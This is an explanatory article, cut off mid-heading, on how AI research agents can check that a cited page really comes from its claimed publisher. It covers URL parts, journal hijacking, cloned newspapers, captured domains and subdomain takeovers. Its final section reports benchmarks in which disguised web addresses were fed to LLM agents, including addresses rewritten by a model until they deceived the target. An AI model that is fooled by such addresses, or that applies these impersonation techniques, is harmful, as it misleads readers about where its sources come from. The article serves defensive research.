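# How AI research agents can verify that a source comes from its claimed publisher

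## What a research agent has to verify

A research agent is an AI system that searches the web, opens pages and writes a cited answer with little human supervision. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such systems to the public, and developers build others from a language model and a search tool. An answer's credibility depends heavily on its citations. A figure is more convincing with a link to a national statistics office, but the link justifies that extra confidence only if the page really comes from the office.

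An item is authentic if it comes from the publisher it names. Impostors copy journals, news sites and software repositories to exploit people's trust in the originals, and often no person looks at the page an agent finds before someone relies on the agent's answer. Authenticity is separate from truth, since a genuine press release can be wrong and a forged one can contain accurate figures.

### From query to citation

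Most research agents run the same loop, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarises as "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize". Suppose someone asks an agent how far groundwater has fallen in a region, and the best source is a survey by the Northmoor Institute, a publisher invented for this example.

The agent starts by writing a query, perhaps "Northmoor Institute groundwater survey". The search engine returns pages that match, and an impostor's page can match as well as the institute's own because it contains the same words. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search function that developers can attach to its Claude models, lists four fields for each result: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content. There is no field for a verified publisher. Whoever made the page also wrote its title, so "Northmoor Institute" in a title is an unsupported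 claim. The agent first accepts an identity without proof when it picks a result because of that title.

Some agents write their reports from search results without opening the pages they cite. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, ran two agents 18 times each in October 2026 on a comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent built on an OpenAI model opened official documents and searched inside them. The one built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a page-fetching tool in every run but never used it. Its 18 reports contained 961 citations, all written from what the search had returned. An agent that works this way can't examine the pages it cites for signs of forgery. The experiment was about how agents interpret a user's priorities, so it didn't measure how often either agent would fall for a forgery.

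If the agent does open the page, a tool usually makes the connection for it. That tool may belong to the model's provider or to another company. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, used one outside service (Serper) for search and another (Jina Reader) to retrieve pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents that a fetch returns the address, the content and the time of retrieval. Any information the connection revealed about the server stays with the machine that made it, so the agent relies on the tool for the server's identity and usually has no record to inspect. The text may also be older than it looks, because the tool stores copies of pages and may return one of those. This matters for a captured address, which is a genuine publisher address that an outsider has taken over, because the stored text may date from before the current holder had the address.

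A page may show its claimed publisher's name, a copyright line, a list of authors and a reference number, but an impostor can type all of these. An agent that infers the publisher from them is relying on the page's own text to establish where the page came from.

The last step is the citation. In OpenAI's web search tool, a citation consists of an address, a title and a position in the answer. Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited text. The agent may write something like "according to the Northmoor Institute", but nothing in the citation record shows that the page came from the institute. Some designs add a review before the user sees the answer. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes one in which a separate agent checks that every claim is properly attributed to its source. Such a review can catch a claim with the wrong link, but it would miss a forged page that was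 quoted faithfully and linked correctly.

### The parts of a web address

The address is the one piece of evidence in this chain that a page's author can't write entirely at will. Part of it is free invention, though, and an agent needs to know which part. Suppose the Northmoor Institute publishes at `northmoor.example`, and a search returns this:

`northmoor.example.filehost.example/northmoor/groundwater-survey?source=northmoor.example`

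(The address ends in "example", which internet standards reserve for illustrations, instead of an ordinary ending such as "org".) The institute's name appears three times in the address, but the institute may have had nothing to do with any of them.

| Part | In this address | Who decides what stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | `northmoor.example` | The holder of the registrable domain |
| Registrable domain | `filehost.example` | The person or organisation that registered it |
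| Public suffix | `example` | The registry that runs the suffix |
| Path | `/northmoor/groundwater-survey` | The operator of the server |
| Parameters | `source=northmoor.example` | Anyone who writes the link |

Everything before the first single slash is the host name, and its hierarchy runs from right to left. The public suffix is at the right-hand end. The Public Suffix List defines it as a name under which internet users can, or historically could, register names directly, such as "com" or "co.uk". WHATWG's *URL Standard*, which browsers follow when they parse addresses, defines the registrable domain as the public suffix plus the one label in front of it. Here that is `filehost.example`. Whoever registered it can put any words to the left of it, including "northmoor.example", without asking anyone.

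The reason lies in how the domain name system finds the server for a name. The machine fetching the page sends the host name to a resolver, a server that looks up names. Unless the resolver has already stored the answer, it queries the root servers to find the machines responsible for the suffix. It then queries those machines to find the name servers that the holder of `filehost.example` has designated. Finally, it queries these name servers for the full host name, which web.dev, Google's site for web developers, calls a fully qualified domain name. They reply with an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network, and the fetching machine connects to that address. The lookup never involves the Northmoor Institute's own name servers.

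Under the WHATWG standard, the path segments after the slash in a web address have no predefined meaning. They often refer to folders or files, but the server's operator can name them after anybody. Anyone can append parameters to a link, and many servers ignore those they don't recognise. An address may also include a username before an @ sign, so `northmoor.example@filehost.example` leads to `filehost.example`. The standard classes this as an error, but parsers that follow the standard still process the address.

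An agent should compare the registrable domain with the publisher's and disregard the rest of the address. This works for an institute with its own domain, but the agent must find where the registrable domain begins. A program that keeps only the last two labels would reduce every address ending in "co.uk" to "co.uk". According to the Public Suffix List, no algorithm can find the boundary because each registry sets its own policy, so volunteers maintain the list by hand. An outdated copy gives wrong answers. WHATWG warns against treating the registrable domain as a hard security boundary, since different programs hold different versions of the list.

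Shared hosting makes the comparison harder still. Some services give each customer a subdomain. *The Public Suffix List* (2020), a guide from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, uses the blogging service Tumblr as an example. GitHub, which hosts software, also gives users subdomains for their websites, under `github.io`. The list itself treats `github.io` as a public suffix, so `whatwg.github.io` counts as a registrable domain, separate from other sites under `github.io`. On `github.com`, the account name is in the path, so the registrable domain identifies GitHub but not which user uploaded the file.

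This affects any allowlist, a list of publishers or domains accepted in advance. OpenAI's search tool lets a developer restrict results to up to 100 domains and automatically includes their subdomains. Including subdomains is sensible when a publisher has its own domain, but a developer who enters `github.io` may admit every site hosted there. Some network firewalls already use the Public Suffix List to reject such entries.

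Even finding the correct boundary doesn't show who holds the domain name. An outsider can register a lookalike of the publisher's domain, so the part that the agent checks can itself be deceptive. WHATWG lists the digit 1 and the letter l as a confusable pair, along with "m" and "rn".

### Certificates, DOIs, ISSNs and repositories

Four other kinds of evidence supplement the address. The first is a certificate, a signed file stating that a cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name. When a machine opens an encrypted connection to a site, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. Most certificates don't identify the organisation behind the domain, so the holder of a lookalike domain can obtain a valid one.

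A DOI is a persistent identifier for a publication, registered with a record that includes the publication's current web address. Its prefix was originally assigned to one registering organisation. An impostor can print a real article's DOI on a forged page, so the DOI is evidence only after the agent looks up its record and compares it with the page.

An ISSN is an eight-character number that identifies a journal or other serial title. It distinguishes journals with similar names and helps locate a title in an index. A hijacked journal, a fraudulent website that uses a real journal's title and details, also displays the real ISSN.

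Software repositories and sites that host AI models or preprints publish material for many account holders under the same domain, so the agent has to establish who controls the account. Some files also have a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which account, source code and build process produced the file.

### Four separate questions

These kinds of evidence answer different questions, and much confusion about "verified" sources comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another. An agent with a page in front of it faces four:

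1. Is the connection really to the server that this name designates?
2. Does the name belong to the publisher that the agent takes it for?
3. Did that publisher issue this item?
4. Is the item true?

A valid certificate shows that the connection to a domain is secure, but not that the claimed publisher controls the domain. An impostor's lookalike domain can have a valid certificate. So can a publisher's real domain after someone else has taken it over, and a list of publishers' domains compiled before the takeover will still match that domain to the original publisher.

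Knowing who owns a domain name doesn't prove who issued an item found there. If the Northmoor Institute runs a public forum on its own site, a visitor can post a forged survey there, and the forgery's address will contain the institute's domain name. A university library may also keep an exact copy of the real survey on its own server. The institute did issue that text, but the library's address can't show it, so the agent needs a signature from the institute or the original to compare with the copy.

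Checks on origin can answer the first three questions, but establishing truth requires evidence about groundwater. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an example from that year's incidents with autonomous AI agents, in which agents exchanged messages on a channel where anyone could post under any name. After impersonation occurred, the agents began tying messages to a key that others could check. This made it easier to trace a message to its sender but did not show whether the message was accurate. The paper also describes a rumour from a human crisis that gained credibility because it was worded like a release from the military spokesperson.

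Research agents show some of the same weakness. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes agents to misleading documents, varied how credible the source of a false answer appeared to GPT-5.4. Apparent credibility changed how often the agent adopted the false answer, but the false answer still had a large effect when its source lacked strong institutional authority. Better authenticity checks would therefore help against sources that impersonate a publisher, but an agent may still believe a false answer from a source that impersonates no one.

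### How an agent's position differs from a reader's

A research agent handles too many sources for a person to check where each one came from. In the runs by Sharma and Suchdev, each agent's searches returned roughly a hundred source records per report, including some repeats. The OpenAI agent's reports averaged about 17 citations, and the Anthropic agent's averaged about 53. At that volume, even rare mistakes about who published a source will appear regularly across many reports.

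The agent also sees less of each page than a person using a browser does. A browser shows the page's address, layout and logo, while an agent often gets extracted text. For example, the instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, describe a browsing tool that returns "readable content". Losing the logo and layout matters less than losing technical evidence, because an impostor can copy both, and an agent that doesn't see them can't be misled by them. Anthropic's fetch tool, for instance, doesn't support pages that build their content with JavaScript, so an official register that displays its entries that way may come back without them.

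A research agent also has to verify its citations, because they pass its trust in a source on to the reader. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the same assistant may generate a claim, name the authority for it and describe the supporting evidence. Readers could still follow the link, but Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey for a publishers' association in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. Publishers have an interest in that figure, and it measures what users say they would do, not what they do. Actual clicks seem no more common, at least for short summaries. The Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

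Some of those readers are less likely to look when they trust the named source. About a third of the people in the survey that Reeves describes felt no need to click through when they completely trusted the source. A forged page that uses a trusted publisher's name can therefore both deceive the agent and make the reader less likely to check the agent's work.

An agent has an advantage over a reader because it can look up a record for every page it cites, however tedious that is, but its tools may prevent this. For security reasons, Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and the instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* forbid the agent to construct addresses. An agent under such a rule may read a DOI on a page and know where the official record should be, but still be unable to open it. With the Anthropic tool, a developer can get round this by supplying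 a separate lookup tool, because the agent may open any address that tool returns.

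## How publishers are impersonated

Impostors pose as publishers in four ways. They copy a publisher's website at a new address, take over an address the publisher used to control, put a page on a host that people trust, or invent an outlet that looks like a typical newspaper or journal. These methods leave different traces, so a check that detects a copied website may miss an address that an impostor has taken over.

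The fullest records concern academic journals, because researchers have been listing hijacked titles for more than a decade.

### Clones at a new address

An impostor can clone a journal without breaking into anything, using a domain name, a web server and public details such as the journal's title and ISSN. In *Journal hijacking*, Anna Abalkina, who studies academic fraud at the Freie Universität Berlin, gives the example of the *Chinese Journal of Evidence-Based Medicine*, which publishes at `cjebm.com`. The impostors used `cjebm.net`. Someone who knew only the journal's initials couldn't tell from the addresses which was genuine.

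The impostors want authors' money. Many journals charge authors a fee for each article, and many universities require publications in journals covered by large databases such as Scopus. A hijacked journal offers publication within days, without peer review, for as little as $25 an article. In an interview with Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn papers and research fraud, Abalkina estimated that a hijacked journal can earn over $1 million within several months if its papers get into Scopus. The figure is hard to test because she can rarely trace the owners, who often register their domains anonymously.

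Research agents aren't the intended victims, but they can still come across the papers. Google Scholar indexes hijacked journals, and hijackers promote their sites so actively that the sites often appear among the top search results.

#### Which journals they choose

Some of the earliest clones imitated journals that had no website. Physics Today's *Cybercriminals create counterfeit journal websites* (2013) describes false sites for a Geneva scientific society's journal, *Archives des Sciences*, and a Klagenfurt museum's journal, *Wulfenia*. The sites displayed the journals' postal addresses, ISSNs, impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), and editorial boards that included real scientists. Hundreds of researchers lost the fees they paid. Anyone who searched for either journal could find only the counterfeit and had no official page to compare it with.

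Print-only journals have remained a favourite target. *Detecting a network of hijacked journals by its archive* (Abalkina, 2021) found that hijackers also favoured niche titles, journals in local languages and journals that had closed or changed their names. Few people outside a small field will notice a fake version of a niche journal, and a closed journal may have nobody left to complain. The *Journal of Interdisciplinary Cycle Research* became *Biological Rhythm Research* in 1994, and hijackers later used its old title and ISSN. They also cloned the Soviet literary magazine *Novyi Mir* and presented it as a journal for all disciplines.

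Hijackers used to avoid large publishers, which have lawyers and familiar page designs. That has begun to change. In 2024, impostors cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and other large publishers, with pages that differed from the originals only in their addresses. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that Springer has been quick to get clones closed, but a clone of Elsevier's *Journal of Informetrics* was still running after she reported it. Some registrars, the companies that sell domain names, won't act without a court decision.

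#### Sham archives and networks

Abalkina's 2021 study considers how a hijacker can fill the archive of a new website that impersonates an old journal. Leaving the archive empty would put authors off. Articles copied from the genuine journal are easy to trace and would often look out of place, because most clones publish in English on every subject, while the original may, for example, cover medieval weapons in German. New articles cost money to write, so the cheapest solution is to reuse papers from other hijacked journals or from predatory journals, which charge authors fees and provide little or no peer review.

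A clone of the German journal *Waffen- und Kostümkunde* had a website that seemed to date from 2020, but its archive went back to 2014. Abalkina wrote to ten authors whose papers appeared there. Two replied, and both said they had never submitted anything to the journal.

Abalkina found more clones by searching for the reused articles. One script collected article titles from the sham archives, and another searched Google for them and saved the first ten addresses from each search. She then examined the sites that kept recurring, confirmed which were clones and searched for the titles in their archives too. After 57,051 queries she had 62 addresses imitating 57 journals. On average, each clone shared articles with about 33 others. Nine of the domains were registered on the same day, 8 January 2020. She also found a clone of the journal *Drewno* that had not yet begun operating but already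 had a full archive.

Shared texts and registration dates are good evidence that the same people ran many of these sites. They don't show what proportion of all hijacked journals belong to networks, because searching by following shared articles mostly finds sites that share articles. Abalkina has since found several large networks, each with dozens of clones.

More careful impostors copy material from the genuine journal instead of using a sham archive. The false *Hong Kong Journal of Social Sciences*, which Retraction Watch describes as a high-quality clone, included papers from the genuine journal among its back issues. Its operators also added Chinese titles and abstracts, probably by machine translation, to make the English papers look as if they belonged there. The publishing service Centre Mersenne has warned of a site that copied the ISSN, graphic design and texts of the *Journal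 of Lie Theory*. An agent that looks only for recycled articles could miss such copies.

#### How many there are

Abalkina and Retraction Watch started a public list, the Hijacked Journal Checker, in May 2022 with just over 100 entries. By December 2025 it had passed 400, and Abalkina estimated that it was growing by 70 to 80 journals a year. The list keeps closed sites so that people can still explain old citations to them, which means it doesn't show how many clones are online at any moment. The annual figure also depends on how many clones people notice and report, and some operate for only a few months before their owners abandon the address.

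Several networks may impersonate the same journal. Retraction Watch's *How many times can a journal be hijacked?* counts at least five clones of the *Seybold Report*, a trade publication about graphic arts technology. An Indian network created the first in 2020. Rival networks look for the same qualities in a journal, so they choose the same titles. If an agent rules out one false address for such a journal, the next one it finds may also be false.

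Papers in hijacked journals are often poor too. Abalkina cites a study in which 66% of a sample of such papers contained plagiarism, and in 28% at least a quarter of the text matched other sources. Publication in a hijacked journal is also a reason to doubt a paper's content, because the paper has probably had no peer review, even if the real journal is reputable.

#### What gives a clone away

An agent with a reliable record of the journal's own domain can recognise a clone by its address. Without that record, it has to look for weaker signs. WHOIS, a public lookup service for domain registrations, may show that a supposedly old journal's domain was registered last year by someone who hid their name. The papers may be unrelated to the journal's title. Some clones print DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20, although every real DOI begins with 10. In the network Abalkina mapped, most sites used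 free email services for their contact addresses, and all displayed invented impact factors.

A publication fee can also be a sign of impersonation. In July 2025 the Slovenian journal *Kronika* warned authors about a "Kronika Journal" at `kronika.ac`. According to Kronika's *Warning about fraudulent journal* (2025), the site used the journal's ISSN and Scopus details and charged for publication, which the real journal doesn't do. Anyone who reads such a notice will know the site is fake, but an agent that has gone straight to the clone has no reason to look for the notice.

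Most of these signs can mislead an agent that relies on one alone. A legitimate new journal also has a recent domain, and many honest small publishers use free email or hide their registration details. Retraction Watch's team combines several kinds of evidence before listing a site. According to its methods page, the team compares archives and page templates, looks for sudden growth in the number of indexed papers, and checks for citations from unrelated fields.

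### Cloned newspapers

A false newspaper works in the same way, but its makers usually want to spread a story rather than collect fees. In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed a Russian campaign later known as Doppelganger. Its operators had bought dozens of domain names resembling those of European news organisations and copied the websites of at least 17 of these organisations, including *Bild* in Germany, the *Guardian* in Britain and the Italian news agency ANSA. One copy of *Der Spiegel* used the address `spiegel.ltd` instead of the real `spiegel.de`.

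These clones took less work to build than a journal because they needed no archive. The operators could copy a newspaper's page template, insert a false article and leave the other links pointing to the real newspaper, so a reader who clicked on another headline would arrive at genuine reporting. The campaign brought in visitors through social media posts and advertisements, so the clones didn't need to appear in search results.

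Readers could identify the copies by their domain names, or by checking the newspaper's own site, where the article didn't exist. Looking at the page was less useful. Some of the false pages appeared only to visitors from the country the campaign targeted. An agent's fetch tool may connect from a data centre elsewhere, so it could receive different content from a reader in Berlin.

In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it linked to the campaign. A seizure disables those addresses, but the operators can reuse the page template on another domain, which costs little.

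### Captured addresses

Comparing domains fails when the impostor has the publisher's real one. A publisher registers a domain name for a limited period, and if it forgets to renew, anyone may register the name next. Links on other sites, database entries and lists of approved publishers will still lead to that domain after the new holder takes it over.

The *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing in 2021, and its domain expired at the end of 2022. By January 2023 an imitation was running at the same address, as Abalkina recounts in *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*. The hijackers accepted hundreds of papers from many disciplines. Web of Science, a large academic database, indexed 59 papers under the journal's name for 2022 and 2023, all of them suspect because the real journal had already closed. In May 2023 its journal list still directed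 readers to the hijacked site, so anyone who checked the address against that list would have found an exact match.

A lapsed domain can be inexpensive to buy. In December 2021, a seller was asking $3,000 for the domain of the *Journal of Academic Leadership*. It had sold by March 2022, and a fake journal later appeared there.

A journal that is still publishing can also lose an old domain to impersonators. *Linguistica Antverpiensia* began in 1967 at an Antwerp institute for translators, the Hoger Instituut voor Vertalers en Tolken. It relaunched in 2002 with "New Series – Themes in Translation Studies" added to its title, and the University of Antwerp now hosts it, according to the *About the Journal* page of LANS-TTS, as the journal is now abbreviated. The old domain expired, and Retraction Watch reports that fraudulent publishers registered it again in 2021 and used it for a journal with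 the original, shorter title.

Someone connected with the real journal asked for help on a forum for users of its publishing software. In that thread, *Illegal clones of a site*, jamiefowlie lists two fakes. One, at `hivt.be`, used the journal's name but had little else in common with it. HIVT are the initials of the institute that founded the journal, so this was probably the captured address. The other was an almost exact copy of the current site at a different address. A member of the software team thought someone had made it by hand, because some publication dates and characters differed from the original. An agent that judged sites by appearance would have been more likely to accept this copy. It could have accepted the cruder fake at `hivt.be` if it relied on an old list of domains.

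The website of the real journal, LANS-TTS, now has a notice that "Linguistica Antverpiensia" ceased to exist in 2001, with the correct address for LANS-TTS beside it. LANS-TTS doesn't charge authors, so a request for a publication fee in its name is a warning sign.

#### Bohannon's test

In 2015, the journalist John Bohannon investigated for *Science* how often journ
domains were taken over, and Plagiarism Today's *How to Steal an Entire Academic Journal* summarises his findings. He examined about 12,000 journals in the index that Thomson Reuters then ran and found 24 whose domains had recently passed to someone else. Most of the buyers were ordinary domain traders, and about a third of the domains were for sale. Two domains led to working imitation journals, and at least one more led to a half-finished site that was accepting manuscripts.

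That is about 0.2% of the journals, and far fewer had an active impostor. The risk for a single citation is low, but an agent that consults thousands of journals will eventually encounter a captured one. Bohannon also bought a lapsed journal domain himself and redirected it to the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Several academic databases failed to replace the old address with the journal's new one, so he eventually added a link to the real site.

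Between January and June 2026, buyers picked up about 65,000 lapsed domains a day, according to figures from Infoblox, a network security company, in TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. The figure covers all kinds of domains and buyers, so it is weak evidence about publishers in particular. But with so many re-registrations, a publisher's expired domain is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

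An impostor may also steal a domain before it expires. Hackers took the domain `iratde.org` from the journal *Talent Development and Excellence* and copied its content to a fake version at `iratde.com`. They submitted 462 articles to academic databases in 2020, more than the journal had in the previous ten years.

#### Why a domain's age can mislead

Hijackers can get past a check for newly registered domains by taking over an old one. When Abalkina looked up a clone of the journal *Cithara*, WHOIS listed 1995 as the registration year. The hijackers had apparently acquired an expired domain and updated its record in January 2020. An agent that checked only the registration date would have counted the domain's age in its favour.

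A change in what the site publishes is more informative. The signs in these cases were a closed journal that resumed publication, a specialist title that suddenly accepted papers on any subject, and an annual output that grew many times over. An agent needs earlier copies of the site or a publication record from elsewhere to notice these changes, because the current page may look consistent.

### Abandoned subdomains

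Public bodies and universities rarely let their main domains expire, but they do lose track of subdomains, and an outsider can take one over without affecting the rest of the site.

Suppose the Northmoor Institute, the invented publisher from the previous section, puts its survey data on a rented cloud server at `data.northmoor.example`. It adds a CNAME, a domain name system record that makes one name an alias of another, to point this name to its site at the cloud company, `northmoor-data.cloud.example`. The institute later closes its cloud account but forgets to remove the record. If the company lets customers choose their own site names, an outsider can open an account, choose "northmoor-data" and receive every visitor to `data.northmoor.example`. An agent that compares registrable domains will still find the right one, `northmoor.example`, even though the outsider controls the site.

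In February 2025 Infoblox found that an attacker had gained control of subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hundreds of new addresses appeared there, and they ranked well in search results because of the agency's reputation. According to Infoblox's report *Hazy Hawk*, named after the attacker, the group looks for DNS records that point to abandoned resources at cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, then registers the resource names. Its other victims included UNICEF, the consulting firm Deloitte and the University of California, Berkeley.

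In April 2026 Alex Shakhov, who runs a security consultancy, found 34 hijacked subdomains at universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford. EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found* reports that the subdomains served pornographic spam and that Google had indexed the pages. *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) traces the takeovers to forgotten alias records like the one in the Northmoor example.

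A record can also point directly to a server's numerical IP address, and cloud companies reuse those addresses. In 2026, the security firm Intruder repeatedly claimed addresses from Amazon's cloud service and looked for ones that other organisations' records still pointed to. *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firm gained five subdomains of `treasury.gov`, the US Treasury's domain, for about $3 each. One 48-hour sweep produced 28 takeovers. Intruder reported the Treasury cases, and the records have since been fixed, but Amazon said it had no plans to change how its service works.

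Other attackers use domain shadowing, in which they gain access to a domain's DNS records and add new subdomains while leaving the existing website alone. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes attackers who did this to government and school domains to promote illegal gambling. CircleID's *Attackers Hijack Government and School DNS Records to Promote Illegal Gambling* reports that they ran two operations across three countries, and notes that conventional website monitoring may miss these attacks.

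The criminals in these cases wanted search traffic and victims for scams. None is known to have published a forged health report on the CDC's subdomain, but they could have, and it would have been harder to spot than pornography on a university's address. An agent would have had to notice that the main site didn't link to the subdomain, or that the subdomain had recently moved to another server. Neither would prove the report was forged, since genuine departments also move servers and publish unlinked pages.

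### Pages on a trusted host

Sometimes an impostor needs only an account or an upload form on a site with a familiar domain. The site may be a public forum, as with the forged survey in the previous section, a university's document repository, or a service that hosts websites for anyone who signs up. The impostor then copies the publisher's name, logo and report layout.

This form of impersonation overlaps with ordinary publishing, because the host is usually just providing its normal service. A repository that accepts uploads doesn't claim to have written them. An agent makes a mistake when it treats the host's reputation as the author's. The same confusion arises with software and AI models, where an attacker may take over a trusted developer's account.

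Large collections can include false sources even if no impostor has uploaded anything to them. Abalkina searched the World Health Organization (WHO) database of COVID-19 research, which then contained more than 318,000 papers, and found hundreds of articles from hijacked journals, Retraction Watch reports. The WHO had gathered its papers from databases that people normally trust, including Scopus, which already contained articles from hijacked journals. An agent that described one of these articles as a WHO source would have named the wrong publisher, even though it found the article on a genuine WHO site.

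When a page is attributed to the wrong publisher, the page itself often shows where it came from. A forum shows who posted a message, a repository may name the person who uploaded a file, and a research database lists the original journal. An agent that receives extracted text may lose these details or overlook them. It can also look for the item on the claimed publisher's own site. A report's absence there is a reason for doubt, though publishers do delete old reports and reorganise their websites.

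### Invented outlets

An invented outlet has no original to compare it with. Its maker needs a plausible name, a domain and enough material to fill the pages, and copies the usual features of a journal or newspaper, such as an editorial board, a list of back issues, bylines or a weather forecast. Language models have made the text easy to produce. Abalkina notes that some hijacked journals already fill their archives with AI-generated articles, and the maker of an invented journal could do the same.

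Elsevier's Scopus database added the journal *Science of Law* in July 2024. When Abalkina examined the journal, she found a sham archive and an editorial board whose members did not seem to exist. The three listed editors supposedly worked at the University of Alabama School of Law, Wichita State University and McGeorge School of Law, but none appeared in the universities' directories or had an author profile in Scopus. After Retraction Watch asked about the findings, Elsevier said it would remove the journal.

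This journal claimed connections with real institutions, so checking its staff exposed it. An agent can do the same if it can open a university's directory. The check works less well for an outlet that lists no staff, or that uses real people's names without permission, as many hijacked journals do.

Political campaigns use invented outlets too. Doppelganger's operators ran an invented site, Reliable Recent News, alongside their cloned newspapers. CopyCop, a later Russian operation, uses both methods on a larger scale. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop had created at least 200 fictional media websites since March, aimed at the United States, France and Canada, as well as sites that imitated real media brands. Fake local newspapers are convenient because few readers elsewhere know which newspapers a town has. NPR, the American public broadcaster,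 has uncovered a network of them.

This form is hard to screen out because honest new publications can look the same. A newsletter that two reporters started last month also has a recently registered domain, few past articles and no entry in any index. Rejecting every unknown outlet would lose some good sources, but an agent that accepts one should at least avoid presenting it as an established authority.

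### Which question each form exploits

The table below applies the previous section's three questions about origin to each of the four forms of impersonation. None of the forms requires an attack on the connection. Even with an abandoned subdomain, the agent reaches the outsider's server because the publisher's own forgotten DNS record points there.

An invented outlet can pass all three checks because it owns its domain and really did issue its articles, but the agent is mistaken about what sort of organisation it is. Captured addresses have two rows in the table because an expired domain and an abandoned subdomain exploit weaknesses in different questions.

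| Form | Connection reaches the designated server? | Name belongs to the supposed publisher? | Publisher issued the item? | Question exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone at a new address | Yes | No, an outsider registered it | No | Who owns the name |
| Captured address: expired domain | Yes | No longer, though old lists still match | No, if it appeared after the capture | Who owns the name |
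| Captured address: abandoned subdomain | Yes, but an outsider runs the server | Yes | No | Who issued the item |
| Page on a trusted host | Yes | Only if the host is the supposed publisher | No | Who issued the item |
| Invented outlet | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the three |

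## How well AI agents recognise false addresses and impostor pages

The ideal way to measure how often impostors fool research agents would be to plant pages that imitate real publishers among an agent's search results and count how many it cites as genuine. Published experiments cover parts of this. Some test whether a model recognises a disguised address or a fraudulent website. Others give an agent false material that doesn't imitate any real publisher. These measure credulity, which is relevant because an agent that readily believes an unknown source is unlikely to be stricter with a familiar name, but they can't show whether the agent would notice an impostor.

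### Disguised addresses

*Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Kong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 kinds of deceptive address on systems in which several AI agents work together. In the simplest arrangement, a travel assistant controlled by the attacker recommended a link, and an auditor judged how risky it was. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers tried each kind of address ten times with no defence, then ten times with each of three defences that other teams had designed against different attacks.

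| Kind of address | Example | Accepted with no defence (of 10) | Accepted in all four settings (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | `googlee.com` | 9 | 37 |
| Changed letter | `goegle.com` | 8 | 34 |
| Repeated name | `googlegoogle.com` | 9 | 32 |
| Attacker's domain, undisguised | `attacker.example` | 8 | 31 |
| Claim in the subdomain | `this-is-an-official-link.www.attacker.example` | 5 | 30 |
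| Real name in the path | `attacker.example/www/google/com` | 1 | 29 |
| Letter from another alphabet | `google.com` with a Cyrillic "o" | 4 | 24 |
| Claim in the parameters | `attacker.example/?this-is-an-official-link` | 6 | 24 |
| Bare IP address | a number in place of a name | 4 | 22 |
| Claim in the path | `attacker.example/this/is/an/official/website` | 2 | 21 |
| Real name in the subdomain | `google.com.attacker.example` | 0 | 7 |

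The auditor was worst at spotting misspelt names and best at rejecting addresses with a real name in the subdomain, as in the Northmoor address from the first section. With no defence, it accepted 51% of the links overall. One of the three defences reduced this to 47%, but the other two raised it above 80%.

Ten runs are too few for a firm ranking, and some of the results are odd. With no defence, the auditor never accepted an address with a real name in the subdomain, but it did so in six of ten runs with the defence that worked best overall. The choice of model also made a large difference. When another agent reviewed the link first, attacks succeeded about 94% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 51% with DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27% with Qwen-Plus.

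The undisguised domain is a special case because an unfamiliar name isn't suspicious in itself. An auditor strict enough to reject it would probably also reject many legitimate sites, and an attack success rate doesn't count those wrongful rejections.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test also led by Kong, used 61,845 disguised addresses built from the domains of real malicious sites. Each address kept the malicious site's registrable domain and had the disguise in the subdomain, path or parameters. It came with a short message for one of ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather, and the agent had to decide whether to accept the address. The instructions warned of possible attacks. Across 12 models, the attacks succeeded between 32.9% and 99.9% of the time.

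The low end of that range is partly due to how the researchers built the benchmark. Where a model accepted fewer than 10% of the addresses in a given situation, they had another model work out why those addresses had failed to deceive it and rewrite them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the lowest score, accepted about 14% of the original addresses on average and 32.9% after the rewriting. The benchmark therefore measures what a persistent attacker can achieve against a known model. Someone who clones a journal to collect authors' fees probably hasn't refined the fake address this way.

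Addresses that imitated a well-known site fooled the models 60.9% of the time, and those with a persuasive phrase, such as "this is a popular food delivery service", fooled them 71.5% of the time. Attacks involving weather sites succeeded most often, at 82.9%, while those involving parcels and food orders succeeded less often. Kong and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious when money or personal details are involved. If so, a research agent looking for a groundwater survey may be easier to fool too, since it isn't paying for anything.

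*MalURLBench* also introduces URLGuard, a filter that judges an address before the agent opens it. The researchers built it by training Llama 2, a small Meta model that had accepted nearly every disguised address, on 280 labelled examples, half of them ordinary addresses. All the malicious examples came from the online shopping situation. In the other nine situations, the attacks' success rate fell by 81 percentage points on average. It dropped to 14% or less in seven of them but was still 61% for music and 70% for weather. A model can evidently learn a lot about addresses from very little training. The published scores cover only malicious addresses, so they don't show how many genuine ones the filter would block.

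Both studies are hard to apply directly to a current research agent. Their models date from 2025 or earlier. In both, a user or another agent supplies the address, whereas a research agent usually gets it from a search engine. The score depends on the model's written judgement, not on whether it then opens or cites the page.

This task may not require a model's judgement. A short program that compares registrable domains, as the first section recommends, would reject every disguise in *MalURLBench*. It would also catch misspelt names if it had the right domain to compare them with.

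### Addresses from a model's memory

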